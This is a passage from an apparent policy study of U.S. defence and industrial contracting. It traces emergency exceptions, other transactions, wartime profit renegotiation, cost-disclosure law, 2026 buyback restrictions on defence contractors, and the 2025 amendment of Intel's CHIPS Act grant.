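After the war, the U.S. Congress restored advertising for bids as the normal method in its *Armed Services Procurement Act of 1947* (1948), but listed 17 exceptions, several of them based on security. Officials could negotiate with a chosen firm during a declared national emergency, when an urgent need would not allow the delay, when the purchase was secret, or when they wanted to keep a supplier available for a future mobilisation. Army laws of 1901 and 1902, which the act repealed, had already exempted emergencies from advertising, but the new act gave the services a much broader list of grounds in a single permanent law.

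The act kept the ban on percentage contracts, the labour laws and a cap on fixed fees, usually 10% and up to 15% for research. It also let agencies audit the books of firms whose costs the government was reimbursing. For secret or mobilisation purchases, a senior official had to decide personally and explain the decision in writing, with a copy to GAO. Congress did not require written findings when officials relied on a national emergency or an urgent need, so the broadest security exceptions had the weakest documentation requirements. President Truman declared a national emergency in December 1950, during the Korean War, and it formally lasted until 1978.

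In 1984 Congress replaced its earlier list of exceptions with seven. The one closest to the old emergency powers covers needs of such "unusual and compelling urgency" that the government would suffer serious injury if it had to invite every possible bidder. Officials must still ask for offers from as many firms as practicable and justify the decision in writing, although they may do so after the award. They cannot use the exception if the urgency results from their own lack of planning, and since 2008 these contracts have generally been limited to one year. The modern exception is stricter than the one it replaced, though the argument for it is the same.

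In 1958 Congress passed a successor to the wartime power, Public Law 85-804, which now forms the U.S. Code chapter *National Defense Contracts*. Its opening clause closely follows the 1941 act. The president may let agencies make or amend contracts without regard to other contracting laws when this would "facilitate the national defense". But Congress restored many of the requirements that Roosevelt had dropped. Officials cannot use the law to negotiate purchases that other laws require them to advertise, or to waive legally required bonds.

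This leaves mainly the power to change contracts after signing. An agency can raise a contract's price without getting anything in return, or release a contractor from damages it owes. It can also promise to cover claims arising from unusually hazardous or nuclear work, even if the contractor was negligent, though not if the contractor's senior managers acted in bad faith. So the law, which began as a way to speed up contracting, became largely a way to rescue or protect firms that already had contracts.

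Congress has changed its oversight of this power several times. In 1973 it required notice of any commitment above $25 million and gave either House the right to block it. It removed the veto in 1990, added a 60-day waiting period in 1991 and raised the threshold to $150 million in 2022. Prices had risen more than sixfold since 1973, so the new threshold was close to the original in real terms.

The law formally applies only during a declared national emergency and for six months afterwards. This is a weak limit, because the United States has had at least one declared emergency in force since 1979, and Congress exempted the law from the 1976 act that regulates emergency powers. The term "national defense" has also been applied more broadly. In April 2020 President Trump extended the law's power to the Department of Veterans Affairs for contracts to fight COVID-19, and declared that this work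 was a national defense function.

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War, provides a similar mechanism for industrial support. It lets the president buy goods, commit to future purchases and pay for new production capacity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2020), Congress has renewed the act more than 50 times, although it let major parts lapse in 1953. Before using section 303 (in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*), the president must find in writing that the product is essential, that industry cannot reasonably be expected to supply it in time, and that the action is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical option. The president must also notify Congress, and needs a new law to spend more than $50 million on one shortfall.

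The president can waive all these requirements in a national emergency, or if he personally finds that a shortage would severely impair national defence. Trump did so on 13 February 2026 in a memorandum published in the Federal Register as *Presidential Waiver of Statutory Requirements* (2026). It covers supply chains for aircraft, ships, satellites, machine tools and microelectronics, among others. A president can therefore put more than $50 million into a chip supplier without a specific vote from Congress, and without first finding that the company would not have invested anyway. The waived requirements apply to the president, not the firm, so waiving them does not remove conditions from any agreement. But officials who don't have to establish that a company needs the money have less reason to consider what the public should get in return.

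### What an other transaction removes

The laws of 1941 and 1958 let officials set aside some contracting rules, but almost none of those rules apply in the first place to "other transactions", federal agreements that are neither standard contracts nor grants. Congress first gave the power to make these agreements to the Pentagon's advanced research agency in 1989, for research projects. It later made the power permanent and extended it to the whole Defense Department, and to prototypes and production.

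GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) explains that the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for buying, does not apply to these agreements. The official and the company can start with a "blank sheet of paper" and negotiate every term. The company may not have to set up an accounting system designed for the government, and it can bargain over who owns the resulting intellectual property. If officials held a competition for the prototype and the prototype works, they can give the same company the production work without another competition, through either a second other transaction or a standard contract.

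To use an "other transaction" agreement for a prototype, the Defense Department must meet one of four requirements. The project can include a "nontraditional" contractor or a nonprofit research institution, or all significant participants can be small or nontraditional firms. Otherwise, the parties must share the cost in a specified way, or a senior official must approve the agreement because of exceptional circumstances. The first two requirements only restrict who participates. Cost sharing is a financial condition, but the department can avoid it by meeting any of the others.

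Supporters of this flexibility argue that the usual rules keep capable companies out of defence work, but not all the money goes to newcomers. Annual spending through other transactions rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, and ten recipients accounted for 57% of the total from 2021 to 2024. Four were management firms that pass money on to groups of companies, four were established contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, and two, Microsoft and AstraZeneca, counted as nontraditional. GAO found that the department had no aggregate data on nontraditional firms' participation and did not know how many prototypes had led to production under standard contracts.

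GAO also looked at 18 weapon systems that had used these agreements for prototypes. Officials planned to switch ten of them to standard contracts for production, explaining that these gave them a better view of a contractor's costs and reduced the risk of overpaying. The sample came from three groups of Army and space programmes and does not represent the department as a whole. Still, it is useful evidence of the rules' value, because officials who had chosen to do without them wanted them back when more money was at stake. In 2025, however, the Secretary of Defense made other transactions the default for certain software programmes, and Trump ordered the department to prefer them more generally.

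### Measured results in war and pandemic

The best-known estimate of losses from emergency contracting comes from the Commission on Wartime Contracting in Iraq and Afghanistan, a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2008. In its final report, in August 2011, the commission estimated waste and fraud at $31 billion to $60 billion. The commissioners assumed that 10 to 20% of the money was wasted and another 5 to 9% was lost to fraud, and applied these rates to about $206 billion of spending on contracts and grants since 2002. The estimate is therefore an informed judgement rather than a total of documented losses.

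It is also weak evidence about exceptions in particular. The commission had no comparable contracts awarded under ordinary rules, and it blamed poor planning and a shortage of contract managers as well as weak competition. KBR won the largest contract, to supply the Army with food, housing and fuel, in a competition in 2001. The Army then added tens of billions of dollars of work that no other firm could bid for. As with the Navy's island bases, the lack of competition mattered most after the first award.

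Congress's pandemic relief law further relaxed the rules for other transaction agreements, removing some duties to report to Congress and some requirements about who could approve an agreement. GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021) used the federal procurement database, corrected with agency records, and examined 15 of these agreements, including all seven for vaccines, worth $8.9 billion. The 15 made up 81% of the COVID-19 money spent through other transaction agreements. Agencies gave speed as a major reason for using them.

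The database showed $7.2 billion going to one management firm, but the firm had passed nearly all of it to five drug companies, which received between $450 million and $2 billion each. Agencies had also failed to label at least $1.6 billion of agreements as pandemic spending. Congress and the public had no other way to follow this money, so someone looking up a vaccine maker could have missed most of what it received. GAO also found that two agencies had no policy for the extra supervision such management firms need when their work comes close to awarding contracts. GAO did not estimate whether the government overpaid, so its review is evidence only of lost transparency.

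### Exceptions outside procurement

Congress created an exception for chip factories in 2024. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions, and a large subsidy can trigger it. Supporters of the exception argued that these studies would delay plants needed for national security. The 2024 law, which President Biden signed that October, spared a subsidised plant from review if construction began by the end of the year, if it received only loans or loan guarantees, or if the award covered no more than 10% of the project's cost. The Commerce Department had expected its awards to cover 5 to 15%, so many projects could qualify on award size alone. Companies still needed the usual permits for air and water pollution. But Congress put nothing in place of the reviews, so local residents lost a formal occasion to object,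 and the government lost a chance to turn its findings into commitments by the company.

Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a member state take the measures it considers necessary for its essential security interests in the production of or trade in weapons and war material. A government that relies on it can award contracts or aid without following the usual EU rules on tenders and subsidies. The measures must not harm competition in goods that are not specifically military, and the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the exception narrowly. In 2008 the court ruled against Italy, which had for years bought Agusta helicopters for its police, fire service and other bodies without a tender. Most chips have civilian uses, so a chip subsidy would be hard to defend under this article, and governments have had to use exceptions that the European Commission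 supervises instead.

World trade law also has a security exception, Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, and a broad reading of it would allow governments to impose more conditions. The agreement restricts discrimination between domestic and foreign goods, so it can prohibit a subsidy that requires local production. Kim, in *Chip Security*, argues that the CHIPS Act would probably breach these rules and would not qualify for the exception, because World Trade Organization panels have limited it to war or a complete breakdown in relations between countries. A broader reading would make it easier for governments to defend rules on where recipients build and whom they buy from, but it would have little effect on wage or profit conditions, which trade law rarely restricts.

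### An order that made waivers harder to get

Federal law bars the military from buying certain metals and magnets from China and a few other countries, but allows waivers when no other supply is available. Trump used a security argument to narrow this exception in an executive order of 20 July 2026. The White House's *Securing America's Defense Supply Chains and Ensuring Domestic Acquisition of Critical Materials* (2026) stops most of these waivers from 1 January 2027 unless the contractor submits a plan that the Pentagon accepts. The contractor must identify the source of the banned material and either document an exhaustive search for alternatives or show that none was available when it bought. It must also set out steps and a strict timetable for removing the material from its supply chain. A company can no longer claim that no domestic source exists if it has not tried to develop one.

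Trump also told the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, to write rules requiring contractors to trace components back to raw materials. The department can consider ending the contracts of companies that fail to replace an unreliable foreign supplier when an alternative exists. Renshaw (2026), in *New executive order tightens defense supply chain waiver rules*, quotes the White House adviser Peter Navarro on the tracing requirement: "This is not paperwork. It is battlefield preparation." Officials rarely defend company disclosure of costs or wages so strongly.

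The order's terms are strict, but its effect is uncertain. Sopcisak, Leibham and colleagues (2026), in *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Defense Supply Chains, Critical Materials*, write that most of the broader duties do not bind contractors until the department issues further policies and rules. Steptoe's *Executive Order Tightens Covered Materials Waivers* notes that only the waiver provisions are limited to the listed metals and magnets, so the later rules could apply to many more suppliers. Trump also protected purchases of critical minerals from companies with grants, loans or equity investment from several federal departments, including Commerce and War. Public support can therefore exempt a company from a security rule that its competitors must follow.

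The same president issued the February waiver and the July order within six months of each other and justified both by threats to defence supply chains, so a change of administration cannot explain the difference between them. The February waiver removed checks on how the government spends money on industry. The July order added checks on where contractors get their materials, but also directed the department to start rescinding regulations that prevent the rapid testing of new suppliers. The president seems to have kept or tightened rules that served his idea of security and dropped those he thought caused delay.

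### Which rules go and which stay

| Exception | What officials can skip | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Act of July 1940 | Advertising, project cost ceilings | Wage and hour rules, ban on percentage contracts |
| Executive Order 9001 | Advertising, competing bids, bonds, enforcement of existing debts | Labour laws, non-discrimination, fee limits, reports to the president |
| 1947 procurement act | Advertising, on 17 grounds | Labour laws, fee limits, audits of cost contracts |
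| Public Law 85-804 | Payment for amendments, enforcement of existing debts | Required advertising and bonds, ban on percentage contracts, notice of large commitments |
| Section 303 waiver | Written findings, notice to Congress, $50 million limit | The purposes for which the president may spend |
| Other transaction | Nearly all standard procurement terms | Entry requirements and whatever the parties negotiate |
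| 2024 chip plant law | Federal environmental review | Pollution permits, other CHIPS Act conditions |

Exceptions most often remove rules about how officials choose a firm and explain their choice. Advertising, competing bids, written findings, notice to Congress and environmental review all delay the start of work, so they are obvious targets for anyone who argues that the country cannot wait. Wage rules do not delay signing in the same way. Wartime contractors could also accept them cheaply, because the government paid the wages under cost-plus contracts. Unions could offer concessions in return, as in 1941, when the building trades agreed not to strike on defence construction as part of a deal that fixed wages and overtime terms.

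The classic exceptions only partly support the erosion hypothesis. They removed procedures that bind the government but mostly left public-interest conditions, and some financial ones, in force. Losing those procedures can still weaken the remaining conditions. An agency that has already chosen its supplier cannot turn to another bidder if the firm refuses its terms. Without a public record, outsiders will also find it harder to notice if the agency forgives a breach.

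When Roosevelt suspended competitive bidding, he had to say so in a published order, and he listed the laws that still applied. In other transactions, however, most conditions apply only if somebody negotiates them, so an official who leaves out a cost disclosure clause has waived nothing and may have nothing to report. A count of formal waivers would therefore miss much of the erosion of conditions in defence other transactions, which have grown tenfold since 2016.

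## Limits on defence suppliers' profits, prices and payouts

When wartime officials stopped taking competing bids, the government lost its main protection against high prices. Congress partly made up for this in 1942 by letting officials take back any earnings on war work that they judged excessive, even under contracts signed before the law existed. This was a much harsher financial condition than any in the CHIPS Act. Congress let the power lapse in the 1970s, and the Pentagon now relies mainly on making some suppliers disclose their costs before the two sides agree a price.

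### Cost-plus contracts and the first profit cap

In 1917 the War Department needed camps, ships and shells whose cost nobody could predict, so it often agreed to pay contractors their costs plus a percentage. Officials knew that this rewarded waste. For the sixteen big training camps built that year, they used a percentage that fell as spending rose and capped the fee at $250,000 a camp. After the armistice, a House committee investigating the department still condemned the camp contracts as extravagant, and "cost-plus" became a term of abuse.

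Popular memory of wartime profits focused on a few very prosperous firms, such as the explosives maker Du Pont, but the historian Mark Wilson (2010) writes in *Taking a Nickel Out of the Cash Register* that it was "not unfounded". He cites a Treasury study of major firms, whose combined after-tax profits rose from $4.7 billion in 1913 to $8.0 billion in 1917, then fell to $5.1 billion in 1918.

Congress included a profit cap in the Vinson-Trammell Act of March 1934, which authorised the Navy to build new warships and aircraft. A company with a contract above $10,000 had to pay the Treasury any profit above 10% of the contract price. If a shipyard sold the Navy a vessel for $4 million and spent $3.4 million building it, the yard made $600,000 and owed the Treasury $200,000. The cap was fixed in law, and an official could check compliance from the accounts. But the yard would have kept $400,000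 whether it spent $3.4 million or $3.6 million, so it had little reason to cut costs below $3.6 million.

This cap came out of peacetime distrust of arms makers, not a foreign threat. A Senate committee under Gerald Nye spread that distrust further in two years of hearings that began later in 1934. Congress lowered the limit to 8% in June 1940, as France was falling. Aircraft makers were slow to sign contracts on those terms, and in October Congress suspended the cap, relying on a new tax on excess profits instead. It also let firms write off the cost of new defence plants over five years. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, wrote in his diary that a capitalist country preparing for war had to let business make money or business would not work. In this case a security argument weakened the limit on profits, although the tax replaced part of what Congress had given up.

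### How renegotiation worked

Eighteen months later Congress reversed course and moved to limit profits. In February 1942 the Supreme Court ruled that Bethlehem Steel could keep profits of about 22% on ships it had built under First World War contracts. The justices said that every American war had brought opportunities for profiteering and that only Congress could provide a remedy. In March a House committee heard that Jack & Heintz, a Cleveland company that made aircraft starters, had paid its president's secretary nearly $40,000 in a year, mostly in bonuses. The House soon voted for a flat 6% limit on war profits.

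Congress chose a more flexible approach in the Renegotiation Act of 28 April 1942. The War and Navy Departments and the Maritime Commission had to put a clause in every contract above $100,000 that let them reopen the price once they could judge the profits with reasonable certainty. Their suppliers had to put the same clause in subcontracts. The departments could also reopen older contracts without the clause if they had not yet made the final payment. From mid-1943, firms with no more than $500,000 a year in war business were exempt.

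A case began with the company reporting its costs and revenues. Officials reviewed the whole year's war work together, so a loss on one contract could offset a gain on another. They could refuse to count unreasonable salaries, bonuses or reserves as costs, so a firm could not hide its profit by paying it to executives.

A price adjustment board then decided how much of the profit was excessive. Congress never gave the boards a formula, but the War Department issued a list of considerations in August 1942, and Congress later wrote a similar list into the law. The Senate Finance Committee's *Data on Renegotiation of Contracts* (1943) sets out the version the House had proposed, under which a board was to consider the firm's efficiency, volume and normal pre-war earnings, how much capital it used and whether the public had supplied it, the risk it had taken, its contribution to the war effort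 and the complexity of its work. A company that had cut its costs and risked its own money could therefore keep more profit than one running a government-built plant at ten times its old volume.

The board called the company to a conference, and most cases ended in an agreement. If they could not agree, officials issued an order for the amount. They subtracted the income and excess-profits taxes the company had already paid on the money, and the rest went to the Treasury. Officials could also lower prices on future deliveries, which saved money without a refund.

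From 1944 a company that rejected an order had 90 days to petition the Tax Court, which considered the case afresh and could raise the sum as well as lower it. The departments, whose officials policed profits most firmly, had opposed this right of appeal. They also objected to a House proposal requiring the board to give companies, on request, a written statement of its facts and reasons.

They were not hostile to business, though. Maurice Karker, who ran a grocery company, and Joseph Dodge, a Detroit banker, both led the War Department's board.

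### What contractors paid back

Jacob and Jennie Lichter ran the Southern Fireproofing Company in Cincinnati. In 1942 they took nine subcontracts on war buildings for about $710,000 in total. In October 1944 the Under Secretary of War decided that $70,000 of their profit, roughly a tenth of the total price, was excessive. They had already paid about $43,000 in tax on that sum, so they owed the remaining $27,000.

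The Lichters refused to pay. They pointed out that four of the contracts predated the law, that none contained a renegotiation clause, and that only two exceeded $100,000. They had also won the work through competitive bidding, under main contracts the government had put out to bid. However, they had not taken their case to the Tax Court.

The tax credit greatly reduced what companies actually lost, as the Lichters' case and three others show.

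| Company | Profit judged excessive | Tax credit | Left to pay | Share left to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Fireproofing, 1942 | $70,000 | $43,000 | $27,000 | 39% |
| General Products (precision parts), 1943 | $628,400 | $514,700 | $113,700 | 18% |
| Alexander Wool Combing, 1942 and 1943 | $67,500 | $51,600 | $15,900 | 24% |
| Lincoln Electric (welding equipment), 1942 | $3,250,000 | about $2,650,000 | about $600,000 | 18% |

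The same is true of the programme as a whole. It recovered an estimated $10 billion to $11 billion before the credit, and perhaps $3 billion after it. Those amounts are about 5% and under 2% of the roughly $200 billion of war production and construction.

Margins are a better measure of how strict the boards were. Wilson cites figures from the economist John Perry Miller showing that renegotiation cut average pre-tax profit from 18.5% of sales to 10.8% at the firms it affected. That was still slightly above the margin the Vinson-Trammell Act had allowed on a warship. Renegotiation was stricter than the old cap mainly because it covered subcontractors throughout the war economy and because the boards could treat inflated costs as profit.

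### Industry's objections and the Supreme Court's answer

Some companies publicly opposed the law. In a 1942 pamphlet, the Northern Pump Company of Minneapolis described it as dictatorship over industry. The *Wall Street Journal* called renegotiation a "menace", and the New York State Chamber of Commerce urged Congress to repeal it.

Manufacturers' most serious complaint was the lack of a standard. A firm could not know what profit it would keep until officials had reviewed the year, and it might not learn why they chose that figure. Manufacturers also feared the end of the war, when orders would vanish and they would have to pay to convert their factories back to civilian production. The House Ways and Means Committee was sympathetic and suggested that boards allow for conversion costs, but the departments strongly objected.

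*Barron's* asked why the country needed renegotiation. With taxes taking as much as 80% of a large company's income, the Treasury was already collecting most of the excess profit. But a firm that keeps only 20 cents of each extra dollar has little reason to control its costs, because the government in effect pays the other 80 cents. A renegotiation board could counter this weak incentive by rewarding efficiency and rejecting padded expenses, and lower prices on future orders countered it directly.

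Industry came close to winning large exemptions in December 1943. The House had already voted to exempt suppliers of machine tools and other goods that did not become part of a finished weapon, and the departments warned that very large amounts of excessive profit would escape renegotiation. The Senate Finance Committee then proposed further concessions. Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau said publicly that the bill contained the seed of a scandal, and usually pro-business newspapers accused business lobbyists of inviting a post-war backlash. Congress kept renegotiation largely intact in the act of February 1944, though it added the higher floor and the appeal to the Tax Court.

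In *Lichter v. United States* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress's constitutional power to raise and support armies includes the power to recover excessive profits on war goods, even from subcontractors and under contracts older than the law. Justice Harold Burton reasoned that if Congress could conscript men, it could certainly limit what manufacturers earned. He noted that soldiers risked their lives for whatever pay the government thought fair, while manufacturers had much better assurance of a reasonable return. He added that the real alternative had been for the government to take over industry, which Congress had rejected as a step towards the totalitarianism the country was fighting.

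The Court also accepted the lack of a formula, because officials had developed workable criteria and Congress had approved them. But Burton conceded that such a final procedure was "capable of gross abuse" and called for careful observance of due process. Because the Lichters had not gone to the Tax Court, the justices never considered whether $70,000 was the right figure. The ruling therefore establishes that Congress may impose such a condition, but it does not show that the boards judged profits accurately.

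Historians disagree about how much all this mattered. Gregory Hooks and Paul Koistinen emphasise an alliance between the military and large corporations that pushed New Deal reformers aside. Wilson notes that nobody had studied renegotiation in depth since the 1950s, and treats it as serious regulation that the military departments ran themselves. His later book, *Destructive Creation* (2016), describes a wartime government that supervised its contractors closely and business leaders who campaigned hard against it. These views are compatible, since the same departments gave large firms most of the contracts and then took back part of the profits. On financial conditions, contractors' profit margins support Wilson's account.

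### From recovering profits to disclosing costs

Congress revived renegotiation in 1951 for the Korean War and assigned it to an independent Renegotiation Board. It later raised the amount of business that brought a firm under the board's jurisdiction from $250,000 to $1 million a year, and exempted many standard commercial products. The board identified roughly $1 billion of excessive profits in about 25 years, around a tenth of what its predecessors had found in a few years during the Second World War.

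The Renegotiation Board's authority over new business lapsed in 1976, and Congress closed the board in March 1979. A *Washington Post* headline on the board's last days called it a "rare profit-maker". It brought in more than it cost, so expense was evidently not why renegotiation failed. Companies disliked renegotiation, few voters had heard of it, and the board had only a small staff to work through a long backlog.

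By then the Pentagon had a different method. After government auditors found that contractors had overstated their costs in negotiations, Congress passed the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962. The act requires a firm to hand over "certified cost or pricing data" before signing a large contract awarded without competition. These data are all the facts that a sensible buyer or seller would expect to affect the price significantly, such as supplier quotations, labour hours and recent production costs. The firm must certify that they are accurate, complete and current.

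If auditors find that a company told the Pentagon a component cost $3 million when it already held a quotation for $2 million, the government can cut the contract price by the $1 million difference plus the profit added to it, and charge interest. If the company did this knowingly, it can also face a penalty as large as the overpayment.

The law does not limit profit itself. A sole supplier can truthfully disclose that it will earn 40%, and a contracting officer with no other supplier can agree without either of them breaking a rule. The law also exempts contracts with adequate price competition, prices set by law and commercial products, and senior officials can waive it in exceptional cases. Renegotiation, by contrast, examined the actual result afterwards. Disclosure helps only if the government negotiator can walk away or insist on a lower price.

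The Pentagon's inspector general tested this protection on TransDigm, a company that buys up makers of aircraft parts, many of which are the only source of the parts they make. A February 2019 report examined 113 contracts, worth $29.7 million, for 47 spare parts. The auditors obtained the company's costs and treated any profit above 15% as excessive. By that standard, TransDigm had overcharged on 46 of the 47 parts by a total of $16.1 million, more than half of what the Pentagon had paid. Its profit on those 46 parts ranged from 17% to 4,451%.

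The officials who bought the parts had followed the rules. The average contract was worth about $260,000, well under the threshold for requiring certified cost data, and the company usually refused when officials asked for uncertified cost data. A second report, in December 2021, covered 107 parts on 153 contracts and found excess profit of at least $20.8 million on 105 of the parts.

TransDigm disputed the method, and the auditors chose the 15% benchmark, which was not a legal limit. They also chose contracts from a company already under suspicion, so the results do not describe defence suppliers generally. But a profit of several thousand per cent is unreasonable by any plausible benchmark, and the reports show how a firm with no competitors can stay below a disclosure threshold by selling in small lots. Although no law required it to, TransDigm refunded the $16.1 million in 2019, after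 a House committee had questioned its executives in public.

The threshold rose from $100,000 in 1962 to $2 million in 2018 and, through an inflation adjustment, to $2.5 million in October 2025. Congress then raised it to $10 million in the defence authorisation act for 2026, for Pentagon contracts signed after June 2026. Prices have risen roughly elevenfold since 1962, so the new threshold is about nine times the original in real terms. Supporters argued that the paperwork slows purchases and deters commercial firms. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group that follows military spending, made strengthening the 1962 law one of its eight requests for the 2027 defence bill (POGO, 2026).

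### Buybacks and dividends in 2026

While the duty to disclose costs was shrinking, the Trump administration introduced a different kind of financial condition. Bloomberg Government's *US Defense Majors Face a $110 Billion Conundrum to Please Trump* (2026) cited Bloomberg Intelligence data showing that the five biggest American defence companies had spent more than $110 billion on buybacks and dividends since 2020, and about $45.5 billion on plant and equipment. On 7 January, Trump complained on social media that shareholders were getting money that should have gone into factories, and he signed an executive order the same day.

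According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order told the Secretary of War to identify contractors that underperform, fail to invest their own capital, give too little priority to government work or produce too slowly, while paying shareholders. The secretary had 30 days to begin, and the companies he named could submit a plan to fix the problems. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the order also gave him 60 days to ensure that new and renewed contracts forbid buybacks and "corporate distributions" during periods of underperformance. The order did not define these terms or say how to measure underperformance.

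The order does not cap the profits a contractor can negotiate, but it bars the contractor from passing them to shareholders while its deliveries lag. This financial condition penalises contractors for breaking a delivery condition. It goes further than the CHIPS programme's invitation to companies to pledge not to buy back shares, because it covers the firm's own cash and gives the government a contractual right to object.

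Staff of Republican senator Mike Lee and Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren reviewed the accounts of the 20 largest listed defence contractors. A letter published by the Office of Senator Mike Lee (2026) reports that combined buybacks and dividends at General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and RTX fell 36%, from $4.2 billion in the first three months of 2025 to $2.7 billion a year later. The senators attributed the fall to the order.

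The timing and pattern of the cuts are consistent with companies trying to satisfy the president at the lowest cost to their shareholders. Breaking Defense's *As defense primes try to mollify Trump, dividends seem likely to continue* (2026) quotes a prediction that companies would cut share repurchases before dividends because investors regard repurchases as more discretionary. Executives from RTX, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and L3Harris stood by their dividends, and L3Harris had just raised its own.

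But comparing two quarters cannot separate the effect of Trump's order from other reasons to keep cash. Munitions orders were growing, which made new plant more attractive. An executive quoted in Breaking Defense's *Amid Trump's broadsides, RTX tells investors it's committed to paying dividends* (2026) cited the returns on new plant to explain a decision to spend more on it and hold the number of shares steady. Lockheed Martin (2026) reported that its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was minus $291 million in the quarter, so it had less to distribute regardless of the order. The order probably accounts for some of the fall, but nobody has shown how much. Comparing contractors with industrial companies that do little military work, or contractors the secretary named with those he did not, would be more informative.

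Presidents can revoke executive orders, and Lee, Warren and the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to make the restrictions permanent. The Senate Armed Services Committee put a version into its annual defence bill in June. Jamison (2026), in *Senate Panel Advances NDAA Measure Restricting Defense Contractor Stock Buybacks*, reports that contractors would have to submit an investment plan for expanding production capacity or face limits on payments to shareholders. The committee also approved language to stop the Pentagon awarding contracts to companies that make such payments without a waiver from the secretary. Under the order an official has to find fault with a company, whereas under the committee's text a company would need permission to make the payments. The secretary could, however, use waivers to exempt favoured firms.

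The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's October *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) urged negotiators to drop the buyback provision, Section 815 of the Senate bill. The Chamber argued that companies fund buybacks with money left over after meeting their investment commitments, and that the rule would deter the commercial firms the Pentagon wants to attract and might drive out some existing suppliers. The letter cites sections of both the House and Senate bills on data rights but only a Senate section on buybacks, which suggests that the House bill has no equivalent.

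The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. POGO reports that a motion to bring the Senate bill to the floor failed by 50 votes to 46, so a committee had backed the buyback provision but the full Senate had not. As of 5 December 2026, the two chambers had not published a final text and the provision was not law.

### Why limits were strict in some periods

The reversal between 1940 and 1942 is the most useful comparison, because the threat, the president and many of the firms were the same. In the summer of 1940, civilian demand was recovering and aircraft and engine makers could decline military work. By the spring of 1942, the government had stopped the production of civilian cars and controlled the supply of metals, so a manufacturer that wanted to stay open could hardly refuse a war contract. The government was by then the dominant buyer and could impose terms that manufacturers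 would have rejected two years earlier.

Sacrifice by the rest of the population made high supplier profits harder for politicians to defend. Burton's comparison with the drafted soldier had been common in letters and editorials throughout the war, and it justified renegotiation on grounds other than efficiency. Doner and colleagues similarly argue that East Asian rulers disciplined firms partly because they were asking so much of ordinary people. But conscription alone was not enough, since the United States also drafted men for Vietnam and Congress did little to strengthen the Renegotiation Board. The Vietnam War took a much smaller share of the economy, and suppliers had civilian customers.

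Public scandal seems to determine when Congress acts, but not how long the rule lasts. Renegotiation came weeks after the Jack & Heintz bonuses, and newspaper criticism saved it in December 1943. Overpricing that auditors uncovered in the 1950s led to the 1962 law. The TransDigm reports led to a refund and a public hearing, but six years later Congress quadrupled the threshold that had exempted such contracts.

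The 2026 order is backed by anger and a powerful buyer, but not by shared sacrifice. It also has less force over companies that depend less on government sales. Lockheed Martin makes close to three-quarters of its sales to the US government, so it has to take the Pentagon's displeasure seriously, and the Chamber's warning about firms leaving is weak in its case. The warning is much stronger for a chip maker or software company that sells mostly to private customers and could give up its military contracts without much harm to its business.

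## How the US chip subsidy agreements were rewritten in 2025 and 2026

Intel won the largest grant under the CHIPS Act in November 2024. Nine months later, the Commerce Department released the company from most of the grant's conditions and took nearly a tenth of its shares. Both versions of the agreement are public, apart from some redacted figures, so readers can check which conditions remain.

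### What Intel accepted in 2024

Under Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024), Commerce would pay up to $7.865 billion, with $7.8 billion for factories in Arizona, Oregon, New Mexico and Ohio and $65 million for training workers. The two sides signed it as an "other transaction" "on such terms as the Secretary considers appropriate", which left them free to negotiate, and later renegotiate, most terms the CHIPS Act did not fix.

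As in other CHIPS awards, Commerce would pay by milestone and could recover its money in stages if Intel finished a project late. Intel's agreement limited recovery to 20% if Commerce expected Intel to finish within a year of the final date.

Upside sharing covered the projects in Arizona, Ohio and New Mexico. Intel's accountants would check each project's cash flow against its threshold three, six and nine years after the project broke even. The parties kept the thresholds and percentages confidential, but the programme's 75% cap limited what the government could collect to about $4.5 billion.

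Intel also promised to pay prevailing wages, run worker and community programmes, report on its progress and open its books to auditors. If a new owner took control of Intel or of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, Intel could avoid a default only by meeting several conditions. For example, Intel and the foundry had to keep spending a combined $5 billion or more a year on American semiconductor research. If the foundry changed hands, Intel had to keep buying at least 60% of its most advanced chips from it.

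### The August 2025 amendment

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Intel's chief executive Lip-Bu Tan and President Trump signed a share agreement on 22 August 2025, published in the company's *Form 8-K* (2025). The government would immediately pay the remaining $5.695 billion of the grant. It would also pay the $3.2 billion Intel was already due under Secure Enclave, a largely secret programme to make chips for defence and intelligence agencies. In return it would get 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, but 158.7 million of them would stay in escrow until it made the Secure Enclave payments. Commerce agreed to treat Intel's obligations under the 2024 agreement as discharged "to the maximum extent permissible under applicable Law".

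The parties settled the details on 27 August in an amendment attached to another filing, Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025). They deleted the milestone schedule, the other conditions for receiving payments, upside sharing and nearly all of Intel's continuing promises. They also deleted the annexes on programme requirements, prevailing wages, reporting and workforce funding. Intel could now move money between projects, and could spend the $65 million meant for training on factories instead. No project could receive more than the statutory limit of $3 billion this way.

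Five conditions stayed in the agreement:

- Intel must spend award money only on eligible uses, which exclude share buybacks, dividends and facilities abroad.
- Neither Intel nor its project companies may become a foreign entity of concern or a "prohibited person", a category that includes people and firms under sanctions.
- Commerce can recover money if Intel fails to complete a project by its final date.
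- The guardrails on expansion in China and on research with certain foreign organisations still apply.
- Intel must carry out the commitments it made under 15 U.S.C. 4652(a)(2)(B)(ii)(II).

That last reference, to the U.S. Code's *Semiconductor incentives* section, covers the worker and community investment that Congress requires of every applicant.

Intel still appears to be subject to a mixture of security, delivery and public-interest conditions. But the parties also changed some definitions, which left several of the surviving clauses with almost no practical effect.

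### Conditions that had already expired

The amendment redefined completion so that all of Intel's projects counted as complete once the company had spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs across them, the amount of the whole award. Intel could count costs going back to 28 February 2023, the day Commerce published its funding notice, and it certified that it had already spent that much.

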